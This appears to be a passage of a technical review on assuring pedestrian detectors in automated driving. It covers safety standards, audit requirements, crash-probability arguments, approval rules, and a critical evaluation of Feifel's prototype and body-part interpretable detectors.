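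| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, as a complement to the two above | Evidence about what the network has learned |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety arguments for autonomous products | Supporting or challenging a claim about perception |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of automated driving systems | Evidence about one component of the system |

None of the five appears to require an interpretable detector. ISO 21448 comes close because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, engineers are expected to understand the weaknesses of the function they release. But they can choose how to do this, and a manufacturer could rely on large numbers of ordinary tests instead of attributes.

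### A proposed duty to explain decisions

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes 50 non-binding requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The group that drew them up included the German Federal Office for Information Security and the car supplier ZF. Under Requirement 33, developers must explain the model's decisions so that an auditor can compare the trained model with the intended design. The group adapted this requirement from a recommendation in ISO 26262 and considered it "highly recommended" at every Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

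The auditors tried their audit on a traffic sign classifier trained on the German benchmark. The classifier's decision had to depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape. The auditors made heatmaps for 60 images from each of the 43 classes, saw that the centre of the image mattered most, and passed the classifier.

That test was too easy because the sign is already in the centre of these pictures, so a classifier that relied on a sticker or a scratch in the middle of the sign could produce a similar heatmap. An auditor could learn more by changing the sign's colour but not its shape, and then its shape but not its colour. The same classifier failed another requirement, reaching 79% accuracy in simulated heavy rain, below the auditors' minimum of 90%. They chose that minimum only as an illustration, but the two verdicts show that an auditor can infer little about performance in bad weather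 from a pass on explanation.

### The Bosch list of safety concerns

Engineers who want to use attribute results under ISO 21448 need to know which problems the results address. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such problems as "safety concerns". Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, later expanded the list to fourteen.

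A safety concern is the source of a weakness in the network, such as a set of training images with no example of a new kind of stop sign. The weakness has no effect until the car meets such a sign. The network then fails to recognise it, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but puts nobody in danger.

The list separates causes from remedies because the same missed sign can have several causes. More training images would help with an unfamiliar sign, but not necessarily with one that someone has covered with a sticker designed to fool the network. Attribute results bear on at least six of the fourteen concerns:

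| Concern | What attribute results can add | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches its output | Edited images show whether a named feature matters | Features that nobody has named |
| Biased data | Miss rates for children, wheelchair users and other groups | The cause of a high miss rate |
| Evaluation that ignores safety | Separate results for large, clearly visible pedestrians | How each miss affects the car |
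| Mismatch between intended and learned behaviour | A way to tell apart detectors with equal average scores | Intentions that nobody has written down |
| Rare cases | Names for the combinations that engineers should collect | Miss rates for combinations with few examples |
| Poor labels | Disagreements that point to possible mistakes | Mistakes that the models share with the labels |

The mismatch in the fourth row is hard to detect any other way. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks can perform equally well on the measure used in training and still have completely different weaknesses.

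Willers and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to get there, so counting such misses in full makes the detector look less safe than it is. Abrecht and colleagues add that a large number of easy cases in an evaluation can hide failures on difficult ones, making a detector look safer than it is.

Attribute results do little to address some other concerns on the list, including unreliable confidence scores and leakage between training and test data. If nearly identical video frames appear in both sets, the measured miss rate for every slice will probably be too low. Attribute outputs can also add to one concern, the side effects of design decisions. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to justify such decisions with evidence about possible harm. A manufacturer that trains a detector with extra attribute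 heads would therefore need to show that the heads do not make it miss more people.

### From a vehicle-level goal to one attribute

A safety argument has to connect a finding about visual attributes, such as legs or pavement, to the claim that the whole car is acceptably safe. Schwalbe developed a template for the part of this argument about the network, with three goals: the network performs safely on a described approximation of the roads where it will be used, it applies the logic that people expect, and its output stays stable under disturbances such as rain, attacks or a shifted camera.

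Attribute evidence belongs mainly under the second goal. Schwalbe divides that goal into claims about attributes, such as "relevant pre-defined concepts are used", and claims about rules, such as the rule that heads belong to people. A detector that has not learned this rule may miss a person when only the head is visible. Schwalbe's probes showed that body parts were readable from the activations, but showing that the detector uses them would also need an intervention.

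Her template starts at the network and does not determine how often a car can afford to miss a head. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, supply that connection. Their template, developed at the University of Waterloo with the car supplier Denso, limits the probability of a crash caused by perception errors:

crash limit ≥ sum over dangerous situations of (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate) + remainder

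Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is the probability that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The remainder covers situations missing from the list. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US catalogue that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. The 0.6% applies only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers.

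Attributes enter one level further down, where the template splits the misperception rate by condition:

misperception rate ≤ sum over conditions of (share of cases × misperception rate in that condition)

Salay and colleagues include an object's shape, colour and size among the possible conditions, as well as weather and lighting. Combining the two templates gives a chain like this one for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars:

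| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Perception errors cause crashes no more often than the agreed limit | The sum over all dangerous situations |
| Situation | People step out between parked cars no more often than a stated rate | Traffic observations |
| Error sequence | Only a stated number of missed frames delays braking too long | Braking calculations and simulation |
| Condition | Parked cars hide the legs of a stated share of these people | Labelled street images |
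| Detector | The miss rate for people with hidden legs is below a stated limit | Slice result with a margin for chance |
| Learned features | The detector finds these people by head and torso, whatever the ground | Edited images |

The last row supports the assumption that the miss rate in the row above will hold on other streets, but it adds no number to the calculation. If the detector relies on pavement as a cue for people, a miss rate measured mostly on people standing on pavements is a poor guide to how often it will miss people who step into the road.

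After retraining, engineers need to measure the detector's miss rates and test its learned features again. They can usually keep the upper part of the argument, because retraining does not change how often people step out from behind parked cars.

### Fourteen missed detections before a crash

A case study in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) shows why the argument needs a level for error sequences. A car with a camera-based detector approaches a stopped car. A tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next, keeps the stopped car in memory when the detector misses it and loses it only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. A miss rate averaged over single images does not distinguish one harmless miss from a sequence of fourteen that can be fatal.

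Salay and colleagues had worked out these numbers for a lidar detector. Their car travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames per second. In the worst case, an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough to cause a crash. The nine frames that the tracker tolerates bring the total to fourteen. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if p is the miss rate per frame and the misses are independent, the probability of at least fourteen is

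P = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55. The researchers estimated p from lidar scans of streets, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| Scenes | Share of scenes | Test frames | Measured miss rate | With 99% margin | Probability of 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
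| Ordinary | 96.5% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 3.5% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighting the two rows by how common their scenes are gives an upper limit of about 0.01%, or one crash per 10,000 stopped cars. The study assumes a stopped car every 500 metres, so the limit works out to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. It is a cautious limit rather than a forecast, because the researchers count every sequence with fourteen misses as a crash.

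Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit because their sample is small, even though the detector's measured miss rate was lower there. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the overall limit would be about nine times lower. In this case, collecting more lidar scans of crowded streets for testing would strengthen the safety argument more than modestly improving the detector.

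The assumption of independent misses matters even more. Suppose the 6.7% consists entirely of unusually shaped cars that the detector misses in every frame. The average miss rate is unchanged, but the probability of fourteen misses rises from 0.00115% to 6.7%, almost 6,000 times as high. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is not valid for unusual cars. Sorting misses by attribute can reveal such a group, and the reviewer can then check how many consecutive frames its misses last. Pedestrians raise the same problem, since a parked car may hide someone's legs for many frames in a row.

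Salvi and colleagues describe the tracker but leave it out of their calculation. They count every miss of a car in the region ahead as dangerous, which gives a rate of 23% per frame. Multiplying this rate by an exposure of 0.0022 per frame and a crash rate of 1 gives a limit of 0.00051, about 2,300 times the limit in the lidar study. Putting 23% into the formula above would not help, because the probability of fourteen misses in 55 frames would be about 40%. But the probability of nine misses in a row would be only about 0.007% if the misses were independent. The result therefore depends heavily on the order of the misses, which reviewers can measure only on video.

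The 2025 study also used readable conditions to restrict where the detector may operate. The researchers learned rules that link misses to weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and excluded two combinations of these conditions from the operational design domain, including very dark images of city streets on clear nights. About 87% of the validation images remained within the domain. When the researchers used the same rules as a runtime monitor on those images, they prevented none of the dangerous misses, so the rules were more useful for describing the domain than for preventing misses within it.

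### How much a clean test result proves

A test with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. Suppose a reviewer changes the ground under 3,000 clearly visible pedestrians and the detector finds all of them. If the true rate of violations is p, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If 3,000 samples contain no violations, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no violations, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 samples. One violation in the 3,000 samples would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

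These figures apply to each slice separately. A test on 3,000 pedestrians provides much less evidence about wheelchair users than about pedestrians overall if only six of them use a wheelchair. The samples also have to be independent. If 3,000 frames show the same 30 people, the reviewer may have little more than 30 independent samples, which would put the limit at about 10%.

Salay and colleagues calculate their margin differently, as 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the measured miss rate and N is the number of frames. When m is 0, the margin is also 0, so a test without misses would appear to show that the detector never misses. The formula is also unreliable when there are only a few misses. The 4.5% miss rate in crowded scenes corresponds to three misses in 67 frames. The formula gives an upper limit of 11% for that rate, but an exact calculation gives about 15%. Using the higher limit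 raises the probability of fourteen misses in a crowded scene from 0.2% to nearly 4%, and the overall limit from one crash per 10,000 stopped cars to about one per 600.

### What approval authorities check

Many countries approve vehicles under UN regulations. Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads. It requires the system to detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead and to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety documentation. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The guidelines published for it in 2024 combine a safety argument with an audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests, and monitoring after release, but the regulation's final text, which assessors must follow, may differ.

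These rules concern what the system detects and how the car responds, so an assessor could use attribute results to choose the physical tests. If the manufacturer's own results by attribute show a high miss rate for people whose legs are hidden, the assessor can ask for a track test in which a dummy steps out from behind a parked car.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving in its operational design domain, and the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the approximation above, showing this from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers also need evidence from simulation and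 component tests.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to cars mostly indirectly, through vehicle legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. One requirement is that users must be able to interpret a system's output. This is weaker than a requirement to show which features a detector relies on, and an assessor could not use it to insist on probes or edited images.

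In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve car models before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. The standards contain no general test for the perception of an automated driving system, although a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. Attribute evidence could be most useful to federal investigators after a series of crashes. If the victims all wore reflective clothing, for example, investigators could ask the manufacturer for the detector's miss rate on people in reflective clothing and for tests in which only the clothing changes.

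## A pedestrian detector built to support its own safety argument

None of these rules requires an interpretable detector, but a manufacturer could build one so that its inner workings supply some of the safety evidence. Patrick Feifel tried this while working at the carmaker Opel and the University of Oldenburg. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) presented a first version. His dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), extended it to named body parts.

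The research began within KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a German programme led by Volkswagen that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. It had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, according to a participant's page, *KI Absicherung*. The programme aimed to find the weaknesses of AI functions, make them measurable and reduce them, according to Blank (2022), *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*. The partners shared one task, which Schwalbe describes as detecting pedestrians in single frames from a camera or lidar. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the programme's main result was an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence.

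### Centres, scales and prototypes

The 2021 detector builds on a design called CSP, which looks for the centre of each pedestrian. The backbone turns the image into a grid with one cell for every 4 × 4 pixels. Each cell holds 256 activations, which describe a larger region around the cell. One head scores how likely each cell is to be a pedestrian's centre, and another predicts the person's height (the "scale"). The box drawn around the person has the predicted height, and its width is always 0.41 times that height.

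CSP computes the centre score directly from the activations. Feifel and colleagues compute it from distances to prototypes instead. A prototype is a list of numbers, as long as a cell's list of activations, that the network learns during training as a reference point for pedestrian centres. If a cell has activations z and the prototype is p, the dissertation defines the distance as

d = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (z_D − p_D)²

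where D is the number of activations. The detector treats −d as the similarity and rescales it using the average and spread of similarities. It then adds up the weighted results for four prototypes and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

For example, if the only prototype is (0.7, 0.4), a cell with activations (0.8, 0.3) has a distance of 0.02, and a cell with (0.2, 0.9) has a distance of 0.5. If the average similarity is −0.42 and the spread is 0.1, the rescaled similarities are 4 and −0.8. With a weight of 1 and a constant of −2, the sums are 2 and −2.8, which give centre scores of 0.88 and 0.06.

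The training loss is what pulls pedestrians towards the prototypes. In the dissertation it is

L = L_centre + L_scale + L_offset + 0.001 × (d_ped − d_back) + L_balance

The first three terms penalise errors in the boxes. d_ped is the average distance from a pedestrian centre to its nearest prototype, and d_back is the same average for cells outside all the boxes. Minimising the loss therefore moves pedestrian centres towards the prototypes and background away from them. L_balance is meant to stop the network from relying on only one prototype.

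A reviewer can then explain a detection by saying, for example, that the cell's activations were close to prototype 3. This explanation is only partial, because all four prototypes contribute to the score.

### What a prototype stands for

An attribute such as "leg" has a name before training begins because annotators have marked the legs. Prototypes are only numbered, and training gives them whatever values help separate pedestrians from background, so a person has to work out afterwards what those values represent.

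Feifel tried to work out what each prototype stood for by finding the five pedestrians closest to it. One might have stood for people seen from behind, for instance, and another for people in dark clothes. But he found the four groups hard to tell apart, and he concedes that the reason a pedestrian is assigned to a particular prototype remains hidden.

L_balance may be partly responsible. It penalises differences between a pedestrian's distances to the four prototypes, so four identical prototypes would minimise it, because their distances would always be equal.

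"Close to a prototype" also overstates how similar pedestrians are to the prototypes. In Feifel's plots, pedestrian centres and background form clearly separate groups, but nearly all the distances to the prototype lie between about 2.42 and 2.44, so the two groups differ by less than 1% of that distance. Rescaling can turn this small difference into a confident score, so the detector may work well even though pedestrians are barely more similar to the prototypes than the background is.

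### From a safety goal to the code

In the 2021 paper, Feifel and colleagues borrow a method from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Developers divide each high-level requirement into low-level ones, write code to meet them, and record the links between requirements and code in both directions. A neural network breaks this chain because its parameters are set by training rather than by a programmer. The researchers therefore add a link for learned parameters that have a stated role, such as the prototypes.

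They list six low-level requirements, all of which depend on the prototypes. The table traces one of them and shows the dissertation's safety goals above that requirement.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | Pedestrian detection is acceptably safe |
| Narrower goal | The design reduces the risk of failures from the network's weaknesses |
| High-level requirement | People can interpret the network's inner representation |
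| Low-level requirement | The inner representation has an explicit structure |
| Learned parameters | The prototypes |
| Code | The parts of the loss that pull pedestrians in and push background away |
| Test | Correct detections lie closer to the prototypes than background does |

For the test, the researchers drew a two-dimensional map of the activations from 16 validation images and compared similarities across a larger validation set. Correct detections and background were well separated. Many missed pedestrians were close to a prototype. In these cases, the detector may have recognised the person but drawn a box of the wrong size.

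However, the test is weak evidence of safety. The loss rewards the same separation that the test measures, so a pass mainly shows that training worked. A detector that recognises people partly by the pavement around them could also pass, because each cell's activations also encode its surroundings.

The chain has another gap higher up. Feifel counts a lack of interpretability as one of the network's weaknesses, so an interpretable design removes that weakness by definition, but the chain includes no estimate of how many fewer pedestrians the detector will miss as a result. Salay and colleagues' template, by contrast, connects a crash limit to a measured rate of misperception.

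### Measuring misses near the car

The 2021 paper described its evidence as qualitative and left measurable tests to future work. The dissertation provides "detection metrics", which count missed pedestrians and false boxes, and "assurance metrics", which describe how well the network separates body parts from one another and from the background.

The detection metrics are based on the log-average miss rate, the usual score for pedestrian detectors. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels of false positives, from 0.01 to 1 per image. The 2021 detector with four prototypes scored 13.78% on CityPersons, the pedestrian labels for Cityscapes. A simplified CSP without prototypes scored 14.90%, so the prototypes did not visibly reduce accuracy. The original CSP, which has refinements that the researchers left out of both of these models, scored 11.00%.

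To focus on people near the car, Feifel groups clearly visible pedestrians by stopping distance, as he did in his work with Franke and colleagues. He scores two zones separately. The first extends to 24 metres, for a car travelling at 30 km/h, and the second runs from 24 to 48 metres, for a car at 50 km/h. However, the values he lists add up to 22 and 45 metres.

He also separates "ghost detections", which are boxes that have little to do with any real pedestrian, from other false positives, such as boxes that are too large or slightly out of place. One version of his score limits all false positives and the other limits only ghosts.

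The table compares the dissertation's prototype detector with a baseline that has the same backbone but no prototypes. The test set is the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which show 416 clearly visible people in the nearer zone and 662 in the farther one.

| Score (lower is better) | Zone | Baseline | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting ghosts only | Up to 24 m | 1.16% | 0.16% |
| Limiting ghosts only | 24 to 48 m | 3.07% | 3.66% |
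| Limiting all false positives | Up to 24 m | 2.18% | 0.92% |
| Limiting all false positives | 24 to 48 m | 5.07% | 6.89% |

Feifel emphasises the prototype detector's improvement close to the car, but it did worse on both scores in the farther zone. By his own reasoning, a car travelling at 50 km/h also needs to detect people there in time.

The fall from 1.16% to 0.16% is also less impressive than it looks. Missing one of 416 people is a miss rate of 0.24%, so a score of 0.16% is possible only if the detector missed nobody at one or more of the nine levels. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the program must have replaced the zero with a small number. A detector that misses five people at every level scores 1.20%. If it instead misses nobody at one level, and the program replaces that zero with, say, 10⁻¹⁰, the score falls to 0.15%. Finding five more people at a single level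 could therefore account for a change as large as the one in the table.

The way Feifel chose the final detectors adds to the uncertainty. He tested each one on the validation images after every pass through the training images, kept the version with the best score, and reported its results on the same validation images. Training could include more than a hundred passes, so the best score probably overstates the detector's performance. When he retrained the baseline and selected it by the new score, its result in the nearer zone improved from 2.61% to 1.16%, a bigger change than the one he attributes to prototypes.

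### Body parts in place of unnamed prototypes

Because the prototypes were hard to interpret, Feifel replaced them with one reference point each for "head", "torso", "arm" and "leg". Training pulls cells that annotators marked as legs towards the leg reference point and pushes other body parts and background away from it. If a cell's distance from that point is below a learned limit, the detector labels the cell "leg". A reviewer can compare these named attributes with the annotators' labels.

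But the new design loses the direct link between the reference points and the boxes. The prototype detector computes each centre score from distances to prototypes, whereas the body-part detector computes its boxes in separate heads, as the attribute detector of Mordan and colleagues does. A person's box therefore does not have to depend on their legs. The only direct connection is a final rule that discards any box without a recognised body part, and this rule cannot recover a missed pedestrian.

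Adding body parts has a drawback even without the reference points. On Cityscapes, Feifel gave the baseline an ordinary body-part head and the same final rule. With the backbone used in the table above, the near-zone score that limits only ghosts improved from 1.16% to 0.24%, but the score that limits all false positives worsened from 2.18% to 3.03% because more boxes had the wrong size or position. With another backbone, the latter score rose from 3.93% to 8.87%.

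To test the reference points themselves, he compared this baseline with the new detector on SynPeDS, a computer-generated dataset from KI Absicherung. Its 696 validation images contain 11,700 pedestrians. The dissertation claims better results on all the detection metrics, but this is true for only one of the two backbones. With the other, three of the four scores were slightly worse. At two fixed levels of false positives, the published rates correspond to roughly these numbers of missed people:

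| Permitted per image | Zone | Clearly visible people | Missed by baseline | Missed with reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ghosts | Up to 24 m | 2,083 | 47 | 43 |
| 0.1 ghosts | 24 to 48 m | 2,207 | 25 | 29 |
| 1 false positive | Up to 24 m | 2,083 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 false positive | 24 to 48 m | 2,207 | 20 | 30 |

Most of these differences amount to only about four people, so the reference points seem to have little effect on detection in synthetic images. The detector also marked body parts about as accurately as the baseline, with an average IoU of around 90% in the nearer zone for both.

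### What the assurance metrics measure

The two detectors differ much more in how they arrange their activations. Feifel measures this with a "cluster quality" score:

quality = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the leg reference point, a is the distance to leg cells and b is the distance to background cells. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the quality is 0.875. A score near 1 means legs are much closer than background, and a negative score means they are farther. The median version uses the middle value of each set of distances. The strict version uses nearly the largest distance to a leg and nearly the smallest distance to background.

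The baseline scored −0.19 on the strict version, and the detector with reference points scored 0.91. The baseline has no reference points, so Feifel used the average activations of each body part instead. The comparison favours the new detector because only its loss rewarded short distances.

The new detector's published score is also higher on the strict version (0.91) than on the median version (0.85). It can't be, because the strict version uses a larger a and a smaller b, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong. The ranking of the two detectors is probably right, since the new detector also scores higher on the silhouette coefficient, an older measure of clustering (0.29 to 0.10).

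Feifel adds a significance test, which shows that correctly recognised body parts are closer to their reference points than background is. This result was guaranteed, because the detector recognises a body part only if it is close enough to its reference point.

The strict cluster quality rose from −0.19 to 0.91, but the detector missed about as many pedestrians as before, or slightly more. High cluster quality is therefore poor evidence that a detector will miss fewer pedestrians, at least on images like those it was trained on.

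### From synthetic streets to real ones

The best evidence for the reference points comes from a test under domain shift, in which Feifel trained both detectors on synthetic images and tested them on Cityscapes. He then adapted the new detector to real streets without using labels for the real training images.

During adaptation, a frozen copy of the detector labels the real images. Its boxes count as correct if their confidence is above 0.6, and those between 0.1 and 0.6 are left out as too uncertain. A second copy then learns from these labels and the original synthetic ones. The miss scores below are measured with a limit on all false positives, and the IoU is for body parts in the nearer zone.

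| Detector | Training images | Miss score, up to 24 m | Miss score, 24 to 48 m | Body-part IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Synthetic | 19.79% | 25.82% | 47.9% |
| With reference points | Synthetic | 17.44% | 25.70% | 60.1% |
| With reference points, adapted | Synthetic and unlabelled real | 8.26% | 14.78% | 66.7% |
| Baseline | Labelled real | 3.03% | 5.70% | 74.9% |

Before adaptation, the reference points raised the body-part IoU by 12 percentage points but improved the near-zone miss score by only about 2 points and hardly changed the far-zone score. One would expect this if the reference points mainly help the head that finds body parts, while other heads produce the boxes.

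Adaptation brought a much larger gain, but Feifel did not report the baseline's results after the same adaptation, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the reference points. The result also relied partly on real labels, because he used the labelled validation images to choose the final version.

Training the detector on its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes. If the frozen copy scores a real leg below 0.4, the procedure treats the leg as background and pushes it farther from the leg reference point. A reviewer should therefore check whether the adapted detector finds people the original missed completely, or only becomes more confident about people the original had nearly found.

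### Does built-in interpretability strengthen the safety argument?

Feifel mainly argues that reference points let an engineer predict a result before checking it. The engineer states that legs should lie close together and away from background, builds this into the loss, and then checks whether it holds. An engineer could also calculate cluster quality for an ordinary detector, but would have had no reason to expect a particular result.

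The check has some practical value because a failure would reveal that training had gone wrong, and it would take little effort to repeat after each update. Distances to the prototypes could also make edited images more informative. If changing the pavement moves a pedestrian's activations away from every prototype, the reviewer can see that the detector depends on the pavement, even when its confidence stays above the threshold.

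For a safety argument, though, the prediction has to concern something that affects safety. Feifel's results show that he can control how a network arranges its activations, but not that this arrangement reliably reduces missed pedestrians or that the detector avoids shortcuts. To support those claims, someone would need to train several interpretable detectors and several ordinary ones, change the ground beneath pedestrians, and find that the interpretable detectors miss fewer of them.

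Another objection is that two pedestrians can be similar to the network without looking similar to a person. Suppose one activation responds to the outline of a body and another to pavement, and the prototype is (1, 1). Cells with activations (0.7, 1) and (1, 0.7) are both at a squared distance of 0.09 from it, but the first lacks some of the outline and the second lacks some of the pavement. The distance does not show which feature is missing. The groups that Feifel could not tell apart suggest that this is a real difficulty for prototypes. Reviewers could measure it by asking people to match pedestrians to groups of examples and comparing their choices with the network's.

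Using named body parts partly answers this objection because annotators decide which pixels are legs, but the body-part outputs, like other attribute outputs, can still rely on shortcuts. The 2021 paper also concedes that the layers producing the activations remain uninterpretable, and argues that this is reasonable because the purpose of using a neural network is to learn features.

Feifel acknowledges further limits. His body-part detectors need at least some labelled images and a list of parts chosen in advance, and his safety argument leaves questions of robustness and uncertainty open. The detectors process single images, so they do not use the information in a sequence. They also lack a component that assembles recognised parts into a person, and he suggests adding one. It could link each bounding box to body parts that a reviewer can check.
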